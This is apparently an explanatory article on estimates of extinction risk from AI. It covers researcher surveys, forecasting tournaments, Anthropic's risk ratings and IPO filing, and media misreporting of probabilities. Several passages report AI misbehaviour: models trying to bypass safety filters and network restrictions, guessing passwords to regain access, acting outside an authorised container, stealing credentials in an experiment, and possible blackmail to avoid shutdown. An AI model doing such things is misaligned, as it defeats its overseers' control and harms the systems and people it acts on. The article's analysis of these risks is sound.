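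*Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, from Responsible AI UK, reports a survey that asked more than 4,000 researchers to say in their own words what worried them most about AI, without mentioning extinction. A threat to human existence was named by 3%, malicious use by 11% and misinformation by 9%. These results are compatible with AI Impacts' findings, though the article presents them as a corrective to media hype, because someone can give extinction a 10% chance and still worry more about something that is already happening. AI Impacts' participants had similar priorities. In 2024, 83% of them had substantial or extreme concern about AI making false information easier to spread, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly set goals.

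### Who chose to answer

Nine in ten of the researchers AI Impacts invited in 2024 did not reply. About 760 people, roughly 4% of those invited, gave a probability of at least 10%. The true share among all invited researchers could be anywhere from 4%, if everyone who gave no answer would have given a lower probability, to about 96%, if they would all have given at least 10%. Neither extreme is believable, but the reported 51% fairly describes the field only if the people who replied resemble those who didn't.

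Some people declined to take part because of the subject. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 questions and chose not to answer them, as he explained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. He thought many of them took the existential-risk perspective for granted. If other sceptics did the same, the published figures are too high. Grace and colleagues tried to limit the problem by paying participants and revealing little about the questions in the invitation, but people could still leave once they had seen the questions.

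The bias could also run the other way. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that expert surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about what their field can achieve. But someone who expects AI to become very powerful may expect great benefits, great danger or both, so this optimism doesn't show how likely they think extinction is.

Answers collected at a public discussion of AI existential risk at Harvard University suggest how large selection effects can be. The organisers asked attendees a question adapted from the 2023 survey and reported the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Before the discussion, the mean answer was 50.5%, about three times the researchers' 16.2%. Some of the gap may come from small changes to the question and more than two years of progress in AI. But people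 who choose to attend such an event are not typical, and the study lists self-selection among the likely causes.

The AI Impacts survey team thinks its sample probably includes too few researchers from frontier companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues where AI Impacts drew its list. This further limits the survey's use for judging people like Hubinger. The answers are also old, and predate the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face.

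### Newer and smaller surveys

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported on a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. A survey by the technology publication Cybernews, which questioned 103 researchers online between 1 and 9 October, had matching results.

Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that more than four in ten respondents gave at least a 10% chance to a catastrophe caused by AI this century. AI Impacts' figure is close, at 51%, but it refers to extinction or permanent disempowerment, and "catastrophe" is a looser term. Even if the 103 respondents were a random sample, chance alone could easily move the result by ten percentage points. Reports of the survey give no response rate, so readers can't tell how selective the sample was.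 The survey also took place a month after Coxon's resignation, when the subject was getting heavy news coverage.

The Cybernews answers are more useful for showing which dangers researchers have in mind. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 38% considered misuse by people the greatest risk of the next ten years, and 28% chose effects on society such as the concentration of power. Only 20% chose misalignment, which is Hubinger's main worry. Nearly half expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run.

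The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet polled 50 Nordic researchers and experts in November about the risk of extinction before 2050, or a comparable permanent loss of human control over the future. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that the highest answers, between 60% and 80%, came from three mathematics professors at Chalmers University in Gothenburg. Others called the risk low and the evidence for it very weak. A third group thought that nobody knows enough to give a number, so an average of the answers would leave them out.

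*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a much larger study by MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland, asked 272 international experts to rate 24 risks in late 2025. In this Delphi study, the experts answered in several rounds and could revise their answers after seeing the group's responses. They judged that 18 of the risks each had a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if everyone carried on as usual. With practical precautions, they still put five risks above 10%, including environmental harm and unemployment.

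These experts were estimating the chance of "catastrophic" outcomes, which meant something like more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, rather than extinction. A million deaths would be about one person in 8,000, and a single very destructive hurricane can cost more than $100 billion. A threshold this low makes "more than 10%" a far weaker claim than Hubinger's. If the 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one such outcome would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%, but they aren't independent, since one cyberattack could count under several headings.

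### What forecasters with a record think

The surveys select people for their knowledge of AI, not their forecasting skill. The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, brought together 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI and other dangers, such as nuclear war and pandemics. Participants gave probabilities, argued in teams and could revise their figures. They were volunteers rather than a random sample, so the tournament had no response rate in the usual sense. Many of the experts had ties to effective altruism.

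| Event by 2100 | Median superforecaster | Median AI expert |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction | 0.38% | 3% |
| AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | 2.1% | 12% |

Extinction here included any fall in the human population to below 5,000, so it was slightly broader than Hubinger's event. The forecasts also covered the period to 2100 rather than 2036. Even so, Hubinger's minimum is more than three times the AI experts' median and about 26 times the superforecasters'. Months of argument, with rewards for persuading others, did little to narrow the gap between the experts' and superforecasters' estimates.

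In 2025 the institute checked the tournament's short-range forecasts and found that both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more, despite their forecasting record. Across three benchmarks and a question about the International Mathematical Olympiad, the superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, compared with 24.6% from the experts. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025.

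This is a good reason to distrust the superforecasters' sense of how fast AI will improve, but it doesn't show that the AI experts are right about extinction. Across the whole tournament, the two groups were about equally accurate, and people who forecast well in the short run were neither more nor less worried about extinction than the others. Someone could correct their view of AI progress and still think humans would be very hard to wipe out.

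The institute then investigated why the two camps disagree. In the spring of 2023, it brought together 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters, for eight weeks of reading and discussion. The concerned group put the probability of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at about 20%, and the sceptics put it at about 0.1%. Neither group changed its estimate much. The institute also asked which events before 2030 would change their minds. The most useful question was whether independent testers would find that AI could copy itself, gather resources and avoid shutdown. Learning the answer would, on average, have closed only about a twentieth of the gap between the groups.

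The two groups came much closer when the institute extended the period to a thousand years. The sceptics then gave a 30% chance of a very bad outcome from AI, and the concerned group gave 40%. So a large part of the disagreement was about speed. The sceptics thought drastic change takes a long time and people would adapt along the way, while the concerned group thought AI could change things faster than people could adapt. Hubinger's deadline is ten years, so a reader who expects change to be as slow as the sceptics do will find his figure far too high, even if they agree that AI is dangerous in the long run.

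The Forecasting Research Institute's newer work includes more questions whose outcomes people will be able to check. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts gave roughly a 25% chance that two more of the world's eight largest democracies would slide into authoritarianism by 2040 if AI progress is rapid. This is no substitute for an extinction estimate, but people would still be alive to score the forecast if the event happened.

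### Where Hubinger's figure falls

The table compares the main studies. The event column matters most, because none of the studies used the same event and deadline as Hubinger.

| Study and date of answers | Sample | Response rate | Event and deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 (Grace and colleagues) | 2,778 AI authors | About 15% | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no deadline | Mean 16.2%, median 5% |
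| AI Impacts, December 2024 (Portfolio) | 1,580 AI authors | About 10% | The same | Mean 18.3%, median 10% |
| Persuasion tournament, 2022 | 89 superforecasters, 80 experts | Volunteers | Extinction caused by AI, by 2100 | Medians 0.38% (superforecasters) and 3% (AI experts) |
| MIT and Queensland, late 2025 | 272 experts | Not reported in the abstract | Over a million deaths or $100 billion lost, by 2030 | Above 10% for 18 of 24 risks |
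| Cybernews, October 2026 (Alliancy) | 103 AI researchers | Not reported | AI catastrophe, this century | Over four in ten give at least 10% |
| Svenska Dagbladet, November 2026 (Omni) | 50 Nordic researchers and experts | Not reported | Extinction or permanent loss of control, before 2050 | Highest answers 60–80% |

Hubinger's "more than 10%" is for extinction within the next ten years, while the AI Impacts median of 10% also covers disempowerment that people survive and has no deadline. A researcher at the median could agree with Hubinger only by assigning practically all of that 10% to extinction within ten years. If half of the risk were extinction and a third of that fell within ten years, the researcher's probability for Hubinger's event would be 10% × ½ × ⅓, or about 1.7%.

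Those fractions are invented, and nobody has asked the researchers for the real ones. Even so, Hubinger's estimate is probably well above the typical AI researcher's, and much further above the typical superforecaster's. But about a quarter of the answers to the AI Impacts survey were 25% or higher, and some of those respondents may agree with him about the next decade too.

### People inside the labs

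There appears to be no published survey of a representative sample of frontier-lab employees with which to compare Hubinger's estimate. Such a survey would need staff lists from the companies, a random sample, guaranteed anonymity, and a question that specifies an event and a deadline. The letter that more than 1,300 employees signed in July 2026 is not a substitute, because it doesn't show how likely the signers thought extinction was or what their other colleagues believed.

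The closest thing to a collection of insiders' views is frominside.ai, a website where the nonprofit Palisade Research published video interviews after Coxon's resignation. The interviewees are current or former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic. The interviews include Neel Nanda's figure of at least 10% and Geoffrey Irving's of about half.

Palisade is open about how it chose its interviewees. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Palisade recruited through its own contacts, that those who agreed were mainly people with something to say, and that safety team members are over-represented. By the time of that report, Palisade had recorded 22 interviews and published 12. The only one of the 12 from Anthropic was Jeffrey Ladish, who has left the company. Palisade broadly agrees with Coxon. The interviews are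 good evidence that serious people at these companies hold such views, but they can't show how common the views are.

Other insiders, such as Yann LeCun and Heidy Khlaaf, think the warnings are wrong, and the BBC reported that some current and former lab staff mock them. Neither these sceptics nor Palisade's interviewees are a random sample.

### Who joins, who stays and who speaks

Even a perfect survey of lab staff would describe an unusual group, since people who expect a lot from AI are more likely to work on it. Portfolio mentions that the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's regular panel expects far less progress than the heads of the leading labs do. People who expect powerful AI soon also have to take its dangers seriously sooner, so lab staff could be more worried than other researchers even if they consider the technology itself no more dangerous.

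Worry also affects who takes these jobs and who keeps them. Some people who fear AI refuse to work at a lab, while others join because they hope to make it safer. Nanda says he would leave Google DeepMind if he didn't believe his work directly reduced the risks. Ladish left Anthropic because he thought AI development needed real government oversight. When the most alarmed people resign, the average worry among those who remain goes down, but the public hears more about researchers' fears because resignations with warnings make news.

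Public statements add a further selection effect, because researchers with nothing alarming to report have little reason to speak out. In a hypothetical lab with 1,000 researchers, 200 put the risk at 10% or more and 800 put it lower. If one in ten of the worried group and one in a hundred of the others speak publicly, the public will hear from 20 worried researchers and eight unworried ones. About 71% of those speaking will be worried, compared with 20% of all the lab's researchers, even if nobody lies or exaggerates.

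Lab employees who own shares could lose a great deal if governments halted AI development, which gives them a reason to keep quiet about the risks. Critics suspect the opposite motive, that employees talk about danger to make the product sound powerful. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told her interviewer that viewers should be suspicious of her because the lab pays her. Safety researchers also spend their days looking for ways models fail, which gives them relevant knowledge but may make failures seem more typical than they are. We know whether some of these pressures raise or lower estimates, but nobody has measured by how much, so we can't correct a figure like Hubinger's by subtracting a few points for selection.

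### Combining several people's figures

Readers who see several estimates often want a single number. Suppose five people answer exactly the same question with 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 50%. There are at least three reasonable ways to combine their answers.

The mean is the sum of the answers, 66.1%, divided by five, or 13.2%. The median is the middle answer, 5%. The third method uses odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. A probability of 10% has odds of 0.1 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.111. The five odds are about 0.001, 0.0101, 0.0526, 0.111 and 1. Their geometric mean, the fifth root of their product, is about 0.0358. Dividing this by one plus itself converts it back into a probability of 0.0358 ÷ 1.0358, or about 3.5%.

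The same five opinions can therefore support a headline of 13%, 5% or 3.5%. It helps to see what happens when one person changes their mind:

| Change | Mean | Median | Pooled odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.2% | 5% | 3.5% |
| The highest answer rises from 50% to 90% | 21.2% | 5% | 5.3% |
| The lowest answer falls from 0.1% to 0.01% | 13.2% | 5% | 2.2% |
| The lowest answer falls to zero | 13.2% | 5% | 0% |

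The mean depends heavily on the most worried person's answer and hardly at all on whether the least worried person says one in a thousand or one in ten thousand. Pooled odds respond to both ends, but a single answer of zero makes the pooled result zero. Some of AI Impacts' respondents did answer 0%, so anyone pooling their odds has to replace the zeros with a small number first, and the result depends on the number chosen. The median avoids both problems, but it ignores how extreme the other answers are. A survey report should therefore give the median together with the share of people at or above a given level, such as the 51% who gave at least 10%.

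No method of averaging can correct for shared opinions, whether they come from people or AI models. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* reports how 241 models from 33 developers answered the AI Impacts question. The models learned from text that people wrote, probably including reports of these surveys, so their 10% shouldn't count as 241 more independent estimates.

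Averaging also makes sense only when everyone has answered the same question. Hubinger, Irving and Paul Christiano answered different questions, so the mean of their figures would not be the probability of any one outcome.

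## How personal estimates compare with the companies' own risk statements

In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, put the chance that AI will kill everyone within a decade above 10%. About two weeks later, on 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model calls the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment "low". These statements are compatible because Hubinger's estimate covers AI in general over a decade, while the system card covers one model.

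| | Hubinger's estimate | Anthropic's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Object | AI from any developer, including systems nobody has built yet | Anthropic's own current models, with their safeguards |
| Event | AI kills all humans | Catastrophic harm from misalignment |
| Period | Ten years, to about September 2036 | Present use; Anthropic reviews the rating with each new model |
| Method | Personal judgement, with no published calculation | Tests, monitoring and a written argument |
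| Author | One employee | The company |
| Result | More than 10% | "Low" |

Suppose, hypothetically, that the risk of extinction from AI is 0.1% this year and grows by half every year as models improve. The annual risk would reach about 3.8% in the tenth year, and the risk over the decade would be about 10.8%. Someone who believed these numbers could call today's models low-risk and still agree with Hubinger.

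Hubinger holds both views, and he knows how Anthropic arrives at its ratings. He was an internal reviewer of *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which described the risk from that summer's models as "very low, but not fully negligible".

### The reasoning behind "very low" and "low"

A system card is a lab's published description of a new model's abilities, tests and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, rated the misalignment risk "very low", though higher than for models before Claude Mythos Preview. This is the risk that a model that people rely on heavily, with access to sensitive systems and some ability to hide what it does, could irreversibly make a later global catastrophe more likely, for example by sabotaging safety research.

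Anthropic argued mainly that Opus 5 was no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, whose risk it had already rated "very low", and that its behaviour in tests was no more worrying. During internal use, monitoring caught Opus 5 trying to bypass safety filters or network restrictions, or more rarely to get into a service illegitimately, in fewer than one in 10,000 responses. In one case, an early version that had lost its login to a service tried to get back in by guessing common passwords. Anthropic concluded that the model was trying to finish its tasks and had no aims of its own.

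If the earlier model's rating was too low, a rating based on comparison with that model will also be too low. Three weeks after the Opus 5 card, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic had raised its overall rating from "very low" to "low". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 attributes the change to greater uncertainty, after the company disclosed incidents in which its models had misbehaved during cybersecurity evaluations.

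Opus 5.5 therefore has a worse rating than Opus 5, even though it had the best scores of any model so far on an automated audit of thousands of simulated scenarios, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026). The change from "very low" to "low" reflects how sure Anthropic is about its models in general, so it isn't evidence that Opus 5.5 behaves worse.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes eight claims to support its view that the risk is "low". One is that severe, undetected misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere is "very unlikely". Another is that if such misalignment did exist, the company's safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophic harm. The safeguards are not the strongest part of the argument, so it depends heavily on the claim that such misalignment is very unlikely.

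The estimate also depends on what "very unlikely" and "somewhat likely" mean. If they mean 2% and 60%, the risk from hidden misalignment of this kind is at most 0.02 × 0.4, or 0.8%. If they mean 5% and 55%, it is at most 0.05 × 0.45, or about 2.3%. Both readings are reasonable, which is the problem Sherman Kent found with verbal estimates in 1951.

Anthropic lists as a limitation that models' abilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale". Hubinger has a similar worry about the next ten years, and a low rating for present models can't rule out such a change.

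### Self-improving AI has a separate rating

Hubinger is mainly worried about AI that improves itself, which Anthropic assesses separately from misalignment. In July, Anthropic found that this threat did not yet apply to Opus 5. AI had not doubled the pace of the company's progress for any sustained period, and the model was not close to replacing the company's researchers, especially senior ones.

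In an earlier version of this assessment, from February 2026, Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research in any field was very low. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, concluded in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the company had not adequately supported this claim. METR could criticize the argument without thinking the risk was high. After later testing Mythos 5.1, METR agreed with Anthropic that the model's risk in this area was low.

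The two kinds of risk also overlap. Anthropic's models now do part of its safety research and write much of its code, so a misaligned model could plant flaws in its successors. Anthropic's rating covers deliberate harm of this kind by its current models, but not the possibility that well-behaved models help people build superintelligence before anyone knows how to control it.

### What Anthropic told investors

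Anthropic published the prospectus for its share sale on 26 October 2026. It warns that the company's technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, the danger arises if people misuse AI systems or turn them into weapons, or if the systems replicate or operate with a high degree of autonomy. The filing also says future models might engage in behaviour "resembling blackmail" to avoid shutdown, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans*.

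Risk factors serve a legal purpose, which is to warn investors that they could lose money, as the website The State of AI explained before the filing came out. US law requires a company that sells shares to the public to disclose the main risks of the investment, and buyers can sue if it leaves out an important fact. Lawyers therefore have good reason to list even dangers they consider remote. Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that long lists are common (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*).

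This list is unusually long, though. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counts 69,800 words in the risk section, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing. But we can't infer from the length how likely Anthropic thinks extinction is, because the section also covers competition, lawsuits and a dispute with the Pentagon.

The State of AI expected the lawyers to describe the risk of extinction as ordinary business risks, such as regulation, reputational damage and liability. They did so only in part. Nolan quotes a passage warning that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident, which is a business risk, but the lawyers also kept the words "risks to humanity".

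The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) read the filing closely for *Anthropic Files Its S-1* and was struck that it mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice. He thought the company was downplaying the danger "quite a lot". IBTimes UK quotes a passage in which Anthropic says that people inside and outside the company have raised concerns about this risk. That is weaker than saying that the company shares those concerns, and far weaker than giving a probability.

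### No official probability

No frontier lab appears to have published an official probability of extinction or loss of control. The closest thing to a joint position is a 2023 statement organised by the Center for AI Safety. It called for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority on a par with pandemics and nuclear war, but gave no probability. The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed it, according to the magazine Down To Earth.

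Lila Ibrahim, Google DeepMind's chief AI readiness officer, also signed it. When a reporter asked her in August 2026 how likely she thought extinction was, she said "It's not zero" and that anything beyond that was "just me guessing". She also said it would be irresponsible not to talk about existential risk (Royle 2026, *Google DeepMind chief AI officer warns the odds of AI wiping out*).

Her "not zero" is as uninformative as the ">0%" that some lists give for Sam Altman, but she was candid about why she wasn't more specific.

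Nolan reports that Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has put his own probability at between 10% and 25%. The company did not adopt this figure as the rating in its system cards.

A company has clear reasons to avoid publishing a percentage. It would have to defend the method behind the number and explain every later change. If the number were 10%, the company would also have to explain why it was still building the technology.

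### Whether the warnings are marketing

Anthropic announced on 1 June that it was preparing to sell shares, and Axios noted that Hubinger's post came weeks before an offering that could value the company at $2 trillion. Many people read the post as a calculated attempt to make the product sound powerful, reasoning that a system that might end the world must be able to do office work. The warnings can also make Anthropic look like the responsible choice. Hindustan Times found that the prospectus suggests the company is especially well placed to deal with AI risk.

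The science writer Ball argues more broadly, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, that the industry has spent years cultivating a myth of brilliant men whose inventions ordinary people can't understand, and that calling those inventions dangerous is part of how the myth flatters them. He thinks journalists accepted Jacob Coxon's and Hubinger's claims too readily because the two men build the technology. But he also thinks the industry now seems to believe the myth. If so, the researchers are sincere, and "marketing" is no longer an accurate description of what they are doing.

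The evidence is mostly against the narrower charge that researchers timed their warnings to help sell shares.

Hubinger admitted in a post that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, which a company would not normally want investors to read. Others saw the post as a disastrous blunder. Coxon attacked the company and left before any of his stock vested. Down To Earth lists other departures, including that of the safety researcher Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic earlier in 2026. Some resignations are not evidence about extinction risk. Alex Turner, for example, left Google DeepMind after it permitted what the magazine calls "killer drones".

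The views are also much older than the share sale. Shane Legg gave an estimate in 2011, and Paul Christiano gave figures in 2023. The sale therefore didn't create these beliefs, but a company could still find it convenient to let its staff repeat them at the right moment.

Anthropic seems to have regarded public fear of AI as bad for business. In August, the technology site Gizmodo cited a CNBC report that Anthropic's prospectus would describe public hostility to AI as a key risk factor. This is weak evidence, because companies list nearly everything that could hurt them in a prospectus.

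Comparing what the same people say to different audiences would give better evidence. If fear helped sell shares, we would expect the strongest warnings in the documents that investors read. Mowshowitz found that the prospectus is instead milder than the researchers' posts. Legal caution may explain some of this difference, but the difference is still hard to reconcile with a plan to sell shares through fear.

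Internal messages would be better evidence about the charge. It would look much stronger if they showed communications staff encouraging Hubinger to post, or executives giving far lower probabilities in private than in public. It would look much weaker if they showed that the post alarmed managers, or that probabilities given in private were higher. Coxon's account of franker talk in private counts against the charge, but outsiders can't yet check it.

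It would also help to see whether the companies make sacrifices they wouldn't make just to sell their products. The record is mixed. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company but won't slow down unless the whole industry does. A company might take that position because it sincerely feared less careful rivals or because it simply wanted to keep selling.

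Proof of a sales motive would be a reason to give the companies' word less weight, but it would not show that the risk is small. The incidents and arguments that outsiders can check would carry the same weight as before. Darren Jones, a British politician, took this view in a letter quoted in City AM's *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push*. He noted that some people fear the end of humanity while others dismiss the warnings as "marketing hype", and wrote that governments must step in "either way".

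### Reasons to understate the risk

Companies also have strong reasons to understate the danger they see. Alarming statements invite regulation and lawsuits and can scare off customers. A listed company also has to answer to shareholders every quarter. Straight Arrow News' *Going public puts Anthropic's safety mission under new pressure* points out that analysts could call Anthropic slow and "too safe" if OpenAI released a more powerful chatbot first.

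Mowshowitz sees a deeper conflict in the prospectus. He reads Anthropic's core business plan as recursive self-improvement, and says the company tells investors it will lose to its rivals without it. On that reading, Anthropic is offering shareholders the very process that worries Hubinger most. CBS News notes that Anthropic does acknowledge the danger in the filing, where it says new models might arrive too quickly for it to evaluate them and make them safe.

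The system-card ratings have a similar weakness, because the company that wants to sell a model also rates its risk. Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing its reasoning, inviting METR to criticise it and raising its own rating in August. But outsiders can't fully check the argument without the evidence behind it, which they have had trouble getting.

In August, the US congressman Greg Casar asked Anthropic about the cybersecurity incidents it had disclosed in July. In a follow-up letter of 2 September, he called the company's answers insufficient (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026). Anthropic had not released the logs he asked for. It also had not addressed his question about how many times in the past year a model in use inside the company had acted outside its authorised container, the closed environment it was supposed to stay in. That number would be more useful for judging the "low"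 rating than anything in the prospectus.

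## How to report an estimate without changing it

Most people learn of these figures from a headline, summary or list that shortens the original. Evan Hubinger wrote that AI "could kill all humans" and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." Although his statement was already short, news outlets had changed the speaker, the deadline and the kind of claim within days. Often the same article included the correct version a few lines away.

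### Speaker and deadline

The first sentence of Chen (2026), *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, correctly attributes the figure to Hubinger and gives the period as the next decade. The headline gets both wrong by attaching Hubinger's number to Coxon's name and date. Coxon gave no probability. He wrote that the people building AI believe "it could kill us all by the end of the decade".

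This makes the danger look much closer. If the yearly risk were constant, a 10% risk over ten years would mean about a 4% risk by the end of 2030, and Hubinger probably expects less than that in the early years. A reader who believed the headline and extended it at the same yearly rate would get about 22% for the decade.

The headline also omits "more than", and the article misquotes Hubinger. He wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", which Chen quotes as "no plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Dropping "yet" makes him sound more hopeless than he was.

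The Los Angeles Times made a milder version of the same mistake. The summary at the top of its article attributes the estimate to "AI safety researchers at Anthropic" and sets the deadline at "this decade". In the article, only Hubinger gives a figure, and his is for "the next decade". Two researchers with the same number would seem to confirm each other, so the plural makes the estimate look better supported than it is. "This decade" ends by 2030 at the latest, about six years before Hubinger's deadline. A reporter can avoid giving the wrong deadline by writing "within ten years" or "by 2036".

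### Verbs and quotation marks

Eastern Eye opens its article with Hubinger's "prediction that artificial intelligence could kill all humans". He made no such prediction, since his figure allows an almost 90% chance that people survive. The article is accurate in a bullet point just above that sentence, where he "puts the chance" of extinction by AI in the next ten years above 10%. "Estimates" would also be accurate. "Calculates" and "finds" would be wrong because they suggest a method that Hubinger has not published.

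Adding "could" to an estimate can change its meaning in a less obvious way. Many reports gave Hubinger's view as a more than 10% chance that AI *could* kill all humans. He used "could" in one sentence and gave the number in the next. Taken literally, the combined version is the probability that AI becomes able to kill everyone, which may be far higher than the probability that it does, just as far more drivers could kill a pedestrian today than will. "A more than 10% chance that AI will kill all humans" is clearer.

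Financial Express joined the sentences in this way and put quotation marks around the result, as though Hubinger had written it. Its article is otherwise one of the more careful ones. It explains that the view is personal, that he considers today's models low-risk and that the figure is "not a scientific prediction or an official Anthropic forecast". But it goes too far when it says there is "no hard data" behind the warnings, because it also describes an experiment in which a model stole credentials and attacked infrastructure. That experiment is evidence about an early step towards loss of control, though not about extinction.

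### When the event changes

A 2025 *Behind the Curtain* column in Axios asked what would follow if the people who fear AI were right. It gave Dario Amodei's p(doom) as 10–25%, then said that "the very makers of AI" see "a 1 in 10, maybe 1 in 5, chance it wipes away our species".

Amodei's range comes from a 2023 podcast interview. He was talking about something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation, whether because people misused AI or because the AI itself went wrong. In 2025 he said at an Axios event that he saw a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". Both descriptions cover outcomes that many people could survive.

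The change probably came from the term "p(doom)", which Axios had defined a few lines earlier as the probability that superintelligent AI destroys humanity. Under that definition, any figure called a p(doom) looks like a probability of extinction. The column also presented the views of Amodei and Elon Musk as those of AI's makers in general, although Yann LeCun, then at Meta, had put the risk at practically zero. Axios then asked whether readers would board a plane at those odds. Unlike the probability of a crash on a particular flight, Amodei's range has no clear event or deadline.

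If a speaker used a vague phrase, a reporter should quote it or ask what it meant. Replacing Amodei's "really, really badly" with "extinction" attributes to him an opinion he may not hold.

### One study in several versions

People reporting a study's estimates can leave out its conditions and definitions as easily as they can when reporting a post on X. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the study by the MIT and Queensland researchers, reports experts' ratings of 24 risks in two scenarios. In "business as usual", companies and governments take no new precautions against AI risks, and in "pragmatic mitigations" they take cost-effective ones. The study's definition of catastrophe covers deaths, financial losses and intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as a global collapse of democracy.

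The University of Queensland (2026) announced the results in June, and Axios reported them twice in July. Its *Behind the Curtain* column on engineered pathogens used the study to show how seriously experts take such threats. Axios then ran a news story on the results, *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe*.

| Version | Scenario | Event | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The study, on AI with dangerous capabilities | Both | Over a million deaths, over $100 billion lost or comparable intangible harm | 21.5% as things are, 12% with precautions |
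| University of Queensland | None given | "Catastrophic outcomes from AI" | At least 10% |
| Axios, opening of the news story | None given | Dangerous weapons capabilities or mass harm that "could kill millions" | "One-in-five" |
| Axios, pathogen column | Both | Over a million deaths or $100 billion in damage | 12% with precautions, over 20% without |

Anyone who read only the opening of the news story would think that experts see a one-in-five chance of AI killing millions, whatever people do about it. But a cyberattack that cost $110 billion and killed nobody would count as a catastrophe under the study's definition. The story includes that definition and the business-as-usual scenario further down, but it omits the 12% estimate, so readers can't see that the experts thought ordinary precautions would cut this risk by almost half.

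Axios also misread the ranking. It wrote that five risks "stood out with higher probabilities", but the researchers had chosen those five for their average severity across the whole scale, from negligible to catastrophic. The list includes false information, with a 12.8% chance of catastrophe, but leaves out misalignment, at about 17%. Axios also wrote that the chances stayed above 10% with precautions, but this is true of only three of the five. The chance for competition between AI developers fell to 7%.

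The pathogen column is better, and it gives both figures and the definition in a few short sentences. Its one weakness is the phrase "another 12%" for AI-enabled weapons, which could lead readers to add the two risks together. The researchers note that the categories overlap, since an AI that helps someone make a bioweapon could belong in either. They didn't ask the experts for a combined probability.

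The university's release errs in the other direction. In it, Michael Noetel, who helped lead the study, says the experts saw at least a 10% probability of catastrophic outcomes from AI in the next five years. In the study, that figure applies separately to each of 18 risks under business as usual. It is too low for AI as a whole, because the chance of at least one catastrophe can't be smaller than the chance of the most likely one, which was 21.5%. A reporter who relied on the release would repeat the mistake, so it is worth checking the study itself.

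The definition of a catastrophe can affect an estimate more than anything else. The researchers compared their results with those of forecasting tournaments, where estimates were between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030. One tournament counted only events that killed about 800 million people. The tournament forecasters were different people, but much of the difference between the two sets of results must come from the higher threshold. A report that gives the probability without the threshold leaves out the information readers most need.

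### "Half of AI researchers"

In 2023 the technology critics Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin told audiences that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance that humans will go extinct because they can't control AI. The claim comes from AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, but many others have since repeated it, usually without citing the survey.

AI Impacts contacted about 4,271 people who had published at two major machine-learning conferences, and 738 of them (17%) replied. It asked some of these people how likely "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" was to cause extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median answer was 10%, so at least half of those who answered gave 10% or more. But saying that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of extinction would misreport this result, because it describes only the people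 who answered, and the question covered disempowerment as well as extinction.

It also relies on the more alarming result from two similar questions. AI Impacts asked another group about extinction or disempowerment from AI for any reason, and their median was 5%. The 2023 survey showed the same odd pattern. The wording may explain the difference, but so may chance, especially in small groups. If 150 people answered a question, for example, random variation alone could easily move the share giving at least 10% by eight percentage points.

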